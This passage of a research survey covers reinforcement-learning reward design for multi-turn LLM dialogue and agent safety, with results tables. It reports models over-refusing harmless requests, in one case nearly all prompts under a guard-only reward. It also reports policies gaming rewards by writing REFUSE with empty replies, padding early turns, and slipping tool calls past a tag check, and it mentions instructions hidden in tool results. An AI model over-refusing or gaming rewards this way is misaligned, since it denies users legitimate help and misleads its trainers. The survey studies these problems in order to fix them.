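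| Credit | MATH-500 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole trajectory | 56.6 | 27.9 |
| Each turn's own score | 59.0 | 30.3 |
| Change from the previous turn | 59.8 | 30.4 |
| Comparison with the best score so far | 62.2 | 31.5 |
| The same, plus later results | 63.4 | 31.7 |
| The same, plus alternative replies | 65.2 | 32.2 |

Scoring each turn instead of the whole trajectory added 2.4 points on both tests. Better comparisons added another 6.2 points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming. The alternative replies slowed training by only 3% to 5%, but choosing the turns for them at random brought almost no improvement.

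In the kettle example, the method could reward the refusal. Suppose the checker measures how much of the request the assistant has fulfilled, giving scores of 0, 0 and 1, and all the method's weights are 1. The refund gets +1. The refusal brought no improvement, but the conversation later reached a score of 1. If comparable dialogues reached 0.5 on average, the refusal gets +0.5, even though the conversation succeeded because the customer persisted.

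The third comparison can correct this in some cases. If half of the alternative replies look up the order under the customer's name and pay immediately, the alternatives average 0.5 and the refusal's credit changes to −0.5. If the missing order number made payment impossible at that point, every alternative scores 0 and the refusal keeps its +0.5. Asking for the order number would have been better, but it also scores 0 because the checker scores the alternatives before the customer can answer. The third comparison may also not be applied to stock refusals at all, because their wording is highly predictable.

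A refusal label would help by letting the designer subtract a penalty from the score of a refusing turn, so that refusing and non-refusing alternatives score differently even when none of them solves the problem. Errors in detecting refusals would then also affect the comparison.

The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) covers two other ways to get turn-level credit. One has a language model judge every turn, and the other derives turn rewards from final results without training a separate reward model. *TRACE* (2026) adds turn-level feedback to a final reward for agents on long tasks. *VETTA* (2026) assigns credit within a turn, using one estimate for the whole reply and another for individual tokens. This could be useful for a reply such as "I can't refund this, but I have booked a free repair", whose two halves deserve different credit.

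### Evidence from harmless conversations

No published experiment appears to change only which turns receive a refusal penalty in harmless dialogue. The study of ShallowDefend, a method for training on harmful requests, compares final-turn and per-turn rewards, but refusing is often the right answer to those requests. For harmless conversations, the evidence comes from rewards and penalties for things other than refusal.

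In the nearest experiment, *MICA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to comfort a simulated user. A judge model tracks how far the user's emotional needs are from being met, and each turn's reward is the reduction in that distance. The researchers tried different placements of these rewards. The scores below are averages over three runs on EMPA, a 30-case test.

| Placement of the same rewards | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
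|---|---|---|
| No training | 15.7 | 13.3 |
| Trajectory-level (GRPO) | 28.2 | 33.7 |
| Local | 50.8 | 38.5 |
| Propagated | 54.5 | 36.1 |
| Local and propagated, equally weighted | 58.2 | 41.5 |

Trajectory-level credit did worst on both models. Propagated credit did better than local credit on one model and worse on the other, and an equal mix of the two did better than either.

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of placement, because the baseline changed too. Zhang and colleagues compared local rewards across all turns of a group, but compared returns only with returns on the same turn. This difference may explain why training was less stable with local credit, even though propagated credit should be noisier. On Qwen2.5-7B, the size of the updates peaked at 8.1 with local credit and stayed below 2 with the mix. The researchers attribute this to the larger comparison pool,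 which makes extreme values more likely.

They also varied the mix in steps of 0.1 and trained five models at each step. The models passed an average of 8.0 out of 30 cases with purely local credit, 9.0 with an equal mix and 8.4 with purely propagated credit. The standard deviations were 2.55, 0.71 and 0.55, so the averages are hard to tell apart, but results varied much more from run to run with local credit. In the three-run comparison, the same model had passed only 6.0 cases with local credit and 6.7 with propagated credit. The size of the benefit from mixing is therefore uncertain.

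Conversations were also longer with propagated credit. They averaged 26.9 turns with purely local credit and 32.3 with purely propagated credit, and the increase appeared in both passed and failed cases. Zhang and colleagues consider this desirable because emotional support often takes time, but a customer waiting for a refund would probably prefer a shorter conversation. If propagated credit also lengthens customer service conversations, a designer may need to penalize each turn.

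Song, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Ask or Answer*, do charge for turns. Their system corrects health misinformation and decides on each turn whether to ask the user a question or give its final answer. A question resembles a refusal in that it withholds the answer for the moment. Its reward is

$$r_t(\text{ask}) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(h_{\text{end}})\right] - c \, n_t,$$

where $R(h_{\text{end}})$ is the quality of the conversation when the system finally answers, $n_t$ is the number of questions so far and $c$ is the cost per question. Answering immediately earns the quality available now. The benefit of a question is thus propagated from the end of the conversation, while its cost is local, the same combination as in the second row of the kettle table.

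The researchers then replaced the long-term benefit with the gain on the next turn only. The system's utility (answer quality minus a penalty for its questions) fell from 0.71 to 0.60, the average conversation shrank from 3.56 turns to 2.00, and the share of answers with factual errors rose from 6% to 12%. The system stopped asking questions that would have helped later. Rewarding only the next turn's gain might similarly discourage a kettle assistant from asking for the order number.

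Without a penalty per question, conversations grew to 5.83 turns and utility fell to 0.51. Penalties of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 gave utilities of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.69. Having a penalty clearly helped, though its exact size made little difference within this range. All of these conversations used simulated users, and a language model judged quality.

*Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems* (2018) trained a dialogue system with a reward of 20 for a successful dialogue and a penalty of 2.5 for repeating a question. Doubling the penalty to 5 left the success rate about the same, but raising it to 10, half the reward for success, reduced the rate sharply. The kettle example has the same ratio of penalty to reward. That ratio may not carry over to language models, but propagated penalties add up when a conversation contains several refusals. With no discounting, three refusals at 0.5 each would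 subtract more from the opening turn's return than the refund adds.

The closest published design to a propagated refusal penalty is a penalty for formatting errors. In *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, Ding, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code over at most three turns. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1, a turn with a formatting error loses 0.1, and the discounted return carries both back to earlier turns. In the GRPO version they used for comparison, a formatting error in any turn reduces the whole trajectory's score to 0.

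If refusals replaced formatting errors, the GRPO version would give our kettle dialogue 0, as if the customer had never received the refund. The propagated version, with a discount of 0.9, would give its turns 0.72, 0.8 and 1, so recovering from a refusal would still be worthwhile. A dialogue without a refusal would get 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

Ding and colleagues report an average of 51.26% on five mathematics tests, against 49.78% for GRPO. Their method also gives partial rewards to wrong answers whose code resembles that of correct ones, so the improvement may not come from placement alone. They also compare the returns of all turns in one pool, which can put early turns at a disadvantage. For example, if every dialogue in the pool succeeds without a refusal and the returns for its three turns are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the mean is 0.90, so a good opening question gets a negative advantage. Comparing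 each turn only with the same turn in other dialogues, as Zhang and colleagues do for returns, avoids this.

The search experiments of Wei and colleagues also provide evidence against purely local training. In one variant, they split each dialogue into single-turn examples, each with its own reward. The average score for correct answers was 0.293, compared with 0.447 when they kept the dialogues whole. The models often earned high rewards on individual turns but low rewards for the final answer. Splitting the dialogues also lowered the score when every piece carried the final reward (0.335 against 0.432), so local rewards were not the only cause. Still, a policy trained only on a local refusal penalty might fail in the same way, refusing less often without producing more refunds.

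Keeping dialogues whole does not make up for a flawed reward. In the multi-turn runs of *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, the reward model's score kept rising while performance on a separate test, MindEval, first improved and then declined.

If changing which turns get credit or blame altered when or how often a model refuses, most studies would not detect it. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that evaluation still centers on whether the whole trajectory succeeds. By that measure, an assistant that refuses a valid refund request and then issues the refund a turn later does as well as one that issues it immediately.

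## Training models to refuse harmful requests at the right turn

When a conversation turns harmful, refusing is correct only from a certain turn onwards. Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant when an order will ship, then which courier will bring it, and the assistant answers both questions. The customer then mentions that the order belongs to a former partner who has moved away, and asks for the delivery address. The assistant should refuse only this third request. If it refused the first, it would be useless to ordinary customers. But an assistant that looked at the third message alone might give out the address, since customers often ask where a parcel is going.

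Models handle attempts to draw out harmful help over several turns much worse than harmful requests in a single message. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on conversations in which people had made such multi-turn attempts. The model's last reply was safe in only 38% of them.

Safety training on single exchanges carries over poorly to whole conversations. *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several such training methods on small models that read images as well as text. One of the better methods produced a 73% pass rate on single-prompt tests but only 27% on tests with whole conversations. The two tests have different pass marks, so the drop is only a rough guide to how much safety is lost.

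### Deciding before replying

In ShallowDefend, the method of Ma and colleagues, the policy writes three things in order on every turn: an assessment of what the user wants and whether helping could cause real harm, a one-word decision (COMPLY or REFUSE), and the reply. In the example, the third turn would contain a note that the customer wants someone else's address, the word REFUSE, and a polite "no". The trainer can read the decision directly, so it needs no refusal detector.

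The researchers build each training conversation from a request that they already know to be harmful or harmless, so they also know the correct decision for the last turn. The reward checks it:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \ell_T = g \text{ and the reply on turn } T \text{ is not empty} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\ell_T$ is the decision on the last turn and $g$ is the correct one. Training updates only the last turn, so this is final-turn-only credit. Half of the conversations are harmless, and they match the harmful ones in length and form so that the policy cannot use either as a clue. GRPO samples a large group of sixteen versions of each conversation, so that the group is more likely to contain both decisions.

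Two details of the design prevent reward hacking. The first is the condition on empty replies, without which a policy could collect the reward by writing REFUSE and then nothing. The second is that Ma and colleagues cap each reply at 2,048 tokens. When all turns shared one length budget, the policy used it up by padding its replies to the easy early turns, which left the difficult later turns cut off or unanswered.

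The reward does not check whether the reply agrees with the decision, so a policy could write REFUSE and then help. To test whether the reply follows the decision, the researchers overwrote the decision on 104 harmful last turns. When they inserted REFUSE, even the untrained models replied safely every time. When they inserted COMPLY, the untrained models mostly gave harmful help. The trained models' replies were still far safer, so training had changed the replies as well as the decisions.

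A second version of the method uses a judge, a classifier of harmful content, to classify the last reply instead of relying on the known label. In this version, the policy may also choose SAFE-REDIRECT. This option would not work with the label reward because refusing and redirecting are both acceptable in a harmful conversation, so no single label is correct.

Both versions made the models much safer but also made them refuse harmless requests more often. The table gives percentages. XSTest and XSB are sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

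| Model and training | Safe last replies, average of five tests | Safe last replies, human-written attacks | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 59.9 | 38.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, label reward | 90.4 | 58.5 | 20.4 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, judge reward | 92.9 | 71.1 | 21.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 46.1 | 22.3 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, label reward | 93.4 | 75.2 | 26.4 | 56.8 |
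| Qwen3-8B, judge reward | 87.6 | 63.1 | 16.8 | 42.6 |

Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, which seems generous for a model that refuses more than half of the harmless prompts in XSB. Over-refusal on XSTest also roughly doubled, from 10.0% to 20.4%, and the increase is larger than sampling error because the 95% intervals do not overlap. Adding more harmless conversations to the training mix reduced over-refusal only slightly.

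The three-part format alone accounts for more of the safety gain in some models than in others. With the label version's instructions but no training, Llama-3.1-8B's average safe rate rose only from 59.9% to 66.3%, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 46.1% to 71.8%, more than half of its total gain. When the researchers removed the explicit decision from Llama-3.1-8B's training but kept the assessment, the judge reward and the data, safety fell on every test, and on the human-written attacks it fell below that of the untrained model. Removing the assessment instead reduced safety much less.

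### Training the last turn or every turn

Ma and colleagues also spread the reward over all turns of the conversation instead of giving it only to the last. The resulting model moved towards complying with everything, so it was less safe but had the lowest over-refusal of all the variants.

Their explanation is that easy turns outnumber the decisive one. In a harmful conversation of five turns, the correct decisions might be COMPLY four times and REFUSE once. In a harmless conversation of the same length, all five are COMPLY. If the policy gets both conversations right and every turn shares the reward, training reinforces nine COMPLY decisions and one REFUSE.

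However, this count leaves out the baseline. If all sixteen versions of a conversation contain the same early decisions, the advantages on those decisions add up to zero, so the updates for and against them should largely cancel. Something else may therefore contribute to the drop, such as noise added by training on turns that did not affect the outcome. The experiment does not separate these possibilities, and it covers only Llama-3.1-8B.

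The user's messages are also fixed in advance, in both training and testing. If the policy refuses on turn 2, the scripted user carries on as if the policy had answered, whereas a real user might rephrase the question, explain it or leave. Early refusals therefore do not reduce the policy's reward. The harmless conversations discourage them indirectly, because the policy has to comply at the end of those. But XSTest consists of single prompts, so it does not measure how often the trained model refuses an innocent question early in a long conversation.

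### How far the judges agree

The safe rates above come from one judge, GPT-5-mini. Ma and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of five other judges on 3,738 conversations with the trained Qwen3-8B. Every pair of judges agreed more often than chance, but only moderately, and disagreed on a substantial share of conversations. The policy's own decisions matched the judges' verdicts about as well as those verdicts matched one another, although the judges weren't given the policy's decisions.

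For Llama-3.1-8B with the label reward, the percentage of safe replies to human-written attacks depends heavily on the judge:

| Judge | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.0 | 58.5 | 20.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48.5 | 69.3 | 20.8 |
| StrongREJECT | 50.9 | 74.6 | 23.7 |
| Llama-Guard-3 | 60.3 | 77.8 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 47.3 | 69.6 | 22.3 |
| HarmBench-13B | 49.0 | 73.0 | 24.0 |

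Llama-Guard-3 rates the untrained model about as safe as GPT-5-mini rates the trained one. The gain from training depends much less on the judge, ranging from 17.5 to 24 points. Absolute safe rates from papers that use different judges are therefore hard to compare, while improvements measured by a single judge are more trustworthy. The judges also disagree about individual conversations, which is a reason to use the label reward wherever a trainer knows the correct decision.

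### Counting the worst turn

A single harmful reply can do damage however good the others are, and an average hides it. Hu and colleagues therefore combine the worst turn with the average:

$$R = \lambda \min_t r_t + (1 - \lambda)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Suppose an assistant answers two innocent questions well and then gives out the address, receiving turn rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.63 and the minimum is 0.1. With equal weights ($\lambda = 0.5$), the score is 0.37.

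The formula also changes how much each improvement adds to the score. Raising the worst reward from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about 0.067, while the same increase on a good turn adds about 0.017. In a conversation of ten turns, the worst turn counts eleven times as much as any other. Every turn still receives the same resulting score.

The reward for each turn combines safety, usefulness and faithfulness, so a needless refusal can also be the worst turn. A second model, the tutor, scores the turns. It also writes the user's next message in response to the policy's last reply, which removes one weakness of ShallowDefend's scripts. Before reinforcement learning, Hu and colleagues train the policy on example dialogues with safe and helpful replies.

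In the main test, a conversation passes for safety if its replies score an average of at least 2.8 on a scale from −3 to 3, so one reply scoring 0 fails a ten-turn conversation. The pass rate of a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 12.6% to 55.6% for safety and from 27.1% to 70.3% for helpfulness. The pass rate of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 24.7% to 64.9% for safety and from 46.5% to 72.4% for helpfulness. On SafeMT, a benchmark from another group, the smaller model's safety score rose from 42.3 to 67.0 and its helpfulness score from 18.5 to 43.9.

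The researchers then changed parts of the training for the smaller model:

| Training | Safety pass rate (%) | Helpfulness pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 55.5 | 70.2 |
| Without the combined score | 51.1 | 65.9 |
| Without the tutor's adaptive messages | 51.1 | 64.0 |
| Without the example dialogues | 24.5 | 42.4 |
| Example dialogues only | 41.6 | 57.6 |
| Single-turn examples only | 21.8 | 41.9 |
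| Single-turn examples, then GRPO on single turns | 17.1 | 32.4 |

The combined score adds 4.5 points, a small part of the total gain. The example dialogues alone bring the model to 41.6%. Reinforcement learning on whole conversations then adds about 14 points, whereas reinforcement learning on single turns made the model worse in conversation. All these figures depend on synthetic dialogues and an automatic judge, and both models belong to one family, Qwen2.5-VL.

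### Weighting the turns where the policy wavers

Another approach is to concentrate training on turns where the policy sometimes refuses and sometimes doesn't. TAD-Align, the method that Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, propose, samples eight versions of each conversation and gives every turn a safety score. For turn $t$, with mean score $\bar{s}_t$ and variance $\text{Var}_t$ across the eight versions, it computes

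$$U_t = \text{Var}_t \, e^{-\bar{s}_t}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{U_t}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}.$$

The reward is the sum over all turns of $\alpha_t$ times the safety score plus a tenth of the helpfulness score.

The weighting depends strongly on the scale of the safety scores, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as robust to how an evaluator tends to score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, all eight versions are safe on the two innocent turns, and half of them give out the address on the third. The weights are then nearly equal, at 0.32, 0.32 and 0.37. If only one version in eight protects the address, the third turn's weight is 0.36. On a scale from 0 to 10, the same behavior would give that turn a weight of 0.92.

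The formula also gives the lowest possible weight to turns on which every version is unsafe, the same weight it gives to turns on which every version is safe. Zhu and colleagues write that the exponential term takes care of the unsafe turns, but the formula multiplies that term by the variance, which is zero when all versions behave alike.

In an ablation on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the researchers compared three ways of weighting turns. A win rate above 50% means that a judge preferred the trained model to the original.

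| Weighting | Helpfulness win rate (%) | Safety win rate (%) | Unsafe replies to harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27.4 | 53.5 | 29.5 |
| Minimum safety score | 52.0 | 52.6 | 10.4 |
| Variance-based | 63.2 | 58.2 | 28.1 |

The original model gave unsafe replies 48.9% of the time. Zhu and colleagues prefer the variance-based weights because those weights balance helpfulness and safety. A designer who mainly wants the model never to give out the address would probably choose the minimum, which leaves about a third as many unsafe replies.

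The helpfulness results call for some caution. The helpfulness win rate was 20.8% when helpfulness had a weight of 0 in the reward, 63.2% at 0.1, 26.7% at 1 and 26.2% at 10. Training on helpfulness alone gave 48.0%. The researchers suggest that a large weight disrupts the pattern of refusing first and then explaining. That does not explain why helpfulness alone did better than a weight of 10. Repeated runs would show whether the peak at 0.1 is real.

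In their tests of a second model, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, over-refusal fell from 8.5% to 7.5% on one set of harmless prompts and from 17.0% to 12.8% on another. Safety training evidently does not have to increase over-refusal as much as ShallowDefend did, although the two studies used different models and prompts.

### Learning to refuse before reinforcement learning

TAD-Align's reinforcement learning did little when Zhu and colleagues used it alone. The policy tended to answer even when it had identified the user's intent as harmful. They concluded that the policy had to learn to refuse first, so they added supervised training on about 500 examples, 300 of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. After this stage, the same reinforcement learning worked much better on most tests.

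A likely cause is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the policy already produces. If all eight versions give out the address, there is no refusal to compare them with. Hu and colleagues saw a large drop without their example dialogues, and *Abstain-R1* uses worked examples, both of which are consistent with this explanation. The reward is an unlikely cause, because it gives safety ten times the weight of helpfulness.

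The supervised stage may itself cause excessive refusals. Zhu and colleagues saw them in the version with equal turn weights and connect them with the refusal examples. Reinforcement learning then has to teach the policy when to refuse, and a poorly chosen reward may leave it refusing too much.

### Credit within a single reply

The beginning of a reply largely determines whether the rest will be a refusal. *TRACE* (a safety-training method, unrelated to the agent-training method of the same name) therefore passes credit back from word to word instead of from turn to turn. It trains without conversations, using 400 examples that each contain one harmful request, a safe reply to imitate and a harmful reply to avoid.

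For each token $j$ of the safe reply, the method compares two fixed models, the original one and a copy without its tendency to refuse. The score $r_j$ is the logarithm of the token's probability under the original minus the logarithm of its probability under the copy. A high score marks the token as typical of refusals. The method then adds up the scores from the end of the reply:

$$G_j = r_j + \lambda G_{j+1}$$

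This is the discounted return from the start of the report, applied to tokens. Suppose the words "I", "cannot" and "help" have scores of 0.2, 2.0 and 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.5$, their returns are 1.3, 2.2 and 0.4. "I" now ranks above "help" because it comes just before "cannot". After some rescaling, the returns determine how strongly training reinforces each token. A separate term makes the harmful reply less likely.

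The tests covered seven kinds of multi-turn attack, five of which adapt to the model's replies. An attack counted as successful if the model gave harmful help at any turn. On Llama-3.1-8B, training reduced the average success rate from 59.9% to 27.1%. Across five models, the average rate after training was 29.0%. Each figure is an average of five runs. So single-turn examples can improve safety in conversations if training uses them differently from the methods Hu and colleagues tested.

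A good part of the result comes from passing credit back to earlier tokens. With $\lambda = 0$, where each token gets credit only for its own score, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 43.6% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.9$, which spreads credit too far, the rate was almost as high, at 40.3%.

The model again refused more harmless requests after training. Llama-3.1-8B refused 5.5% of the safe prompts in XSTest before training and 17.2% after training with the default settings. The rate depends on a penalty that limits how much training changes the model. With a different penalty setting, the model refused 12.2% of the safe prompts, and attacks succeeded 31.3% of the time. An earlier method that weights each token by its own score refused about as many safe prompts (11.8%), but attacks on it succeeded 59.3% of the time, so refusing more requests overall does not fully explain the gain in safety.

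### Refusals by models that use tools

A model with tools can do harm before it gives any final answer, for example by looking up the former partner's address and sending it to someone. Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to train refusals of malicious requests by rewarding the policy for making no tool call. The policy learned to attempt tool calls without the tag that the rule looked for. They then trained a classifier to recognize refusals and made the reward depend on both conditions:

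$$R = [\text{no tool call}] \times [\text{the classifier detects a refusal}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. An evasive reply such as "your request is with Finance" now gets no reward, as long as the classifier does not misclassify it as a refusal.

For harmless requests, the policy instead earns its reward by calling a tool correctly without asking for permission. Sensitive requests, such as deleting files, fall between harmful and harmless ones because the user may have good reasons but a mistake would do serious damage. For these, the policy earns the reward if it asks the user to confirm, then acts after a "yes" or holds back after a "no". The simulated user answers at random, so a policy that asks and then always goes ahead fails whenever the answer is "no".

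In the researchers' own tests, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.9 to 99.2 on malicious requests and from 0 to 98.9 on sensitive ones. On a public safety benchmark it rose less, from 15.3 to 69.9. For ordinary tool use, the model's score rose from 56.0 to 97.0 in the researchers' own test but fell from 95.3 to 84.3 on BFCL, a public benchmark of tool calls. A 14-billion-parameter model fell from 95.5 to 68.5 on BFCL. Sha and colleagues describe the losses as small, but 27 points is a lot for a model meant to use tools. The best results come from tests that resemble the training data, and the researchers report no repeated runs.

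These rewards require a label for every request, but MOSAIC, the method in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026), needs no labels. At each step the policy makes a plan, optionally writes a safety check, and then calls a tool, gives its final answer or refuses. Refusing is itself a tool call that ends the task and states a reason, so it is clear whether and when the policy refused.

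The policy makes four complete attempts at the same task, and a judge compares all six pairs to determine the rewards. An attempt gets 1 point for each win and 0.5 for each tie, with small adjustments for format and length. Suppose the task is to find and send the former partner's address. One attempt refuses immediately, another refuses after looking up the order, a third finds the address and then stops, and the fourth sends it. If the judge prefers them in that order, they get 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and their advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A judge that labeled each attempt as appropriate or inappropriate might give the two refusals the same score, although the earlier one is better.

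The judge's instructions define the right moment to refuse. The policy should refuse a clearly harmful task immediately, without attempting a safe version of it. It should not refuse a harmless task even if its tools fail, and in borderline cases it should help. The judge also has a position bias. In one training run, it chose the attempt it read first in about 60% of comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues randomize the order of the attempts, which turns the bias into noise.

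They trained four models and tested them on tasks unlike those in training. The table shows percentages before and after training.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed (separate test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 → 87 | 13 → 15 | 90 → 84 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86 → 89 | 13 → 23 | 44 → 85 |
| Phi-4 | 94 → 88 | 43 → 19 | 78 → 91 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 98 → 98 | 34 → 39 | 84 → 79 |

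The same reward made Qwen2.5-7B refuse more harmful tasks and made the overcautious Phi-4 refuse fewer tasks, both harmful and harmless. A flat bonus for refusing could not have produced both changes. However, the change made Phi-4 somewhat less safe, and two of the other models became noticeably more likely to refuse harmless tasks.

Part of such a design's effect may come from simply offering the option to refuse. As ordinary tool-using agents, GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful tasks. With MOSAIC's instructions and refusal tool, but no training, they refused 92% and 91%. They also began to refuse 19% and 24% of the harmless tasks.

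To see how much the results vary, Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B six more times with identical settings. These models refused between 75% and 94% of harmful tasks, compared with 74% before training, an improvement of 1 to 20 points. The average harm score improved more consistently, from 0.18 before training to between 0.03 and 0.15 in the six new runs. The original run's apparent drop in completed harmless tasks was probably due to chance, since the six new models completed 90% to 95% of them.

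In the ablations, the model refused only 59% of harmful tasks without the written safety check, well below any of the repeated runs. When the judge labeled attempts one at a time instead of comparing pairs, the model refused 79%, which is within the range of the repeated runs. Comparing pairs had a clearer advantage against malicious instructions hidden in tool results. The model followed these in 33% of cases after learning from pairs and in 44% after learning from single labels, a difference that lies outside the 95% confidence interval from the repeated runs.

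## Penalties for refusing requests that should be answered

Several of the safety rewards above also made models refuse harmless requests more often. For example, if a customer asks a shop's AI assistant which acid will kill the limescale in a kettle, a good reply recommends citric acid or vinegar. But an assistant trained only to be safe may refuse because the message contains the words "acid" and "kill".

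### Why a safety-only reward favors refusal

A refusal is almost always safe, and the same refusal fits every message, so the policy can refuse without learning which requests are dangerous. Suppose a guard model rates 97% of the assistant's answers about limescale as safe, and all of its refusals (both rates are invented). If the reward is 1 for a reply rated safe and 0 for any other, the average reward is 0.97 for answering and 1 for refusing, so training slowly moves the policy towards refusing.

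The developers behind the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compared such a reward with a broader one. They trained Qwen3-4B on single prompts with one reply each. Their guard-only reward is 1 if the guard labels both the model's reasoning and its reply safe, and 0 otherwise. Their hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score $H$ from another model:

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10, H) & \text{if the reasoning or the reply is unsafe} \\ \min(-5, H) & \text{if the reply is a refusal} \\ H & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

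The table gives the results in percent. Two judges rated safety, and neither was the guard used in training. The last four columns give scores on tests of general ability.

| Training | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Arena-Hard-v2 | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without reasoning* | | | | | | | |
| None | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
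| Guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| *With reasoning* | | | | | | | |
| None | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| Guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The guard-only model became almost perfectly safe by refusing nearly everything. Its scores in mathematics, programming and science barely changed, so a designer who looked only at safety and general ability would miss the excessive refusals.

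The hybrid reward removed nearly all of the refusals and kept much of the safety gain. How much it kept depends on the judge, since the two judges' scores for the hybrid models differ by 12 to 14 points. The model with reasoning also lost 4.7 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

The refusal column alone does not measure over-refusal, because the test set contains 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the guard-only model without reasoning refused at least 135 of the harmless ones. The hybrid model refused hardly any prompts of either kind, so most of its replies to harmful requests must have been neither unsafe nor recognizable refusals.

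The formula encourages this, because its penalty applies to every refusal, including correct ones. Suppose an attempt to reply without refusing turns out unsafe with probability $p$ and otherwise earns a helpfulness score of $h$. If the two caps set the other scores, refusing earns more only when

$$p > \frac{h+5}{h+10}.$$

With $h = 0$, the policy should refuse only if more than half of its attempts would be unsafe. With $h = 5$, the threshold rises to two thirds. A designer who finds this too risky can increase the penalty for unsafe replies, or penalize refusals only when the request is harmless.

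### Rewarding advice that improves a draft

Many deployed systems use a guard model to replace unsafe replies with refusals, but this can only increase the number of refusals. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead have a second model comment on a draft so that the first model can fix it. Their method, WaltzRL, trains one copy of Llama-3.1-8B as the conversation model and another as the feedback model.

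One of their examples of a harmless request that sounds harmful is "How can I steal someone's heart?" An exchange might go as follows:

1. The conversation model drafts a refusal to help with stealing. During training, a judge model labels the draft an over-refusal, so its reward is 0.
2. The feedback model reads the question and the draft. It marks the draft as safe but over-refusing, and advises the conversation model to treat the phrase as a figure of speech and suggest ways to win someone's affection.
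3. The conversation model sees the advice, but not the labels or the reasoning behind it, and writes a new reply with dating tips. The judge finds this reply neither unsafe nor over-refusing, so its reward is 1.
4. The feedback model receives the difference between the two rewards, which is 1.

If the feedback model marks a draft as neither unsafe nor over-refusing, the user gets the draft unchanged. In symbols, the improvement reward for feedback on draft $c_t$ is

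$$R_{\text{improve}} = R_c(c_{t+1}) - R_c(c_t),$$

where $R_c$ is 1 for a reply that is neither unsafe nor over-refusing and 0 for any other. A correct refusal of a harmful request earns 1, so this reward, unlike the Qwen3Guard hybrid, does not discourage it. The feedback model's full reward is

$$R_f = \alpha \, R_{\text{improve}} \, R_{\text{label}} + \lambda \, R_{\text{label}} + \gamma \, R_{\text{format}}.$$

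$R_{\text{label}}$ is 1 if the feedback model's two labels match the judge's, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the feedback model's output has the required form. The feedback model trains alone first. Then both models train together, with $\lambda$ set to 0 because most drafts are fine by then and rewarding labels would teach the feedback model to call every draft fine.

The researchers multiply the improvement by the label reward because label accuracy fell without this. Feedback that spoils a good draft should receive −1, but the multiplication cancels this penalty. The feedback model intervenes only after marking a draft as faulty, so if the draft was good, the label is wrong and $R_{\text{label}}$ is 0. With $\lambda = 0$, a false alarm therefore goes unpenalized. This may be why the feedback model intervened on 43.1% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench after joint training, compared with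 29.9% before it, even though the drafts had improved. On ordinary requests it intervened only 6.7% of the time.

The table shows the average percentage of unsafe replies on three sets of attacks and of refusals on two sets of harmless prompts.

| System | Unsafe replies | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.5 | 25.7 |
| The same, with a guard model | 9.0 | 29.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without a feedback model | 12.2 | 8.6 |
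| The same, with a guard model | 5.3 | 14.9 |
| Two untrained models | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| Feedback from true labels | 7.0 | 16.6 |
| Feedback model trained, conversation model untrained | 5.1 | 14.2 |
| WaltzRL | 3.7 | 7.6 |

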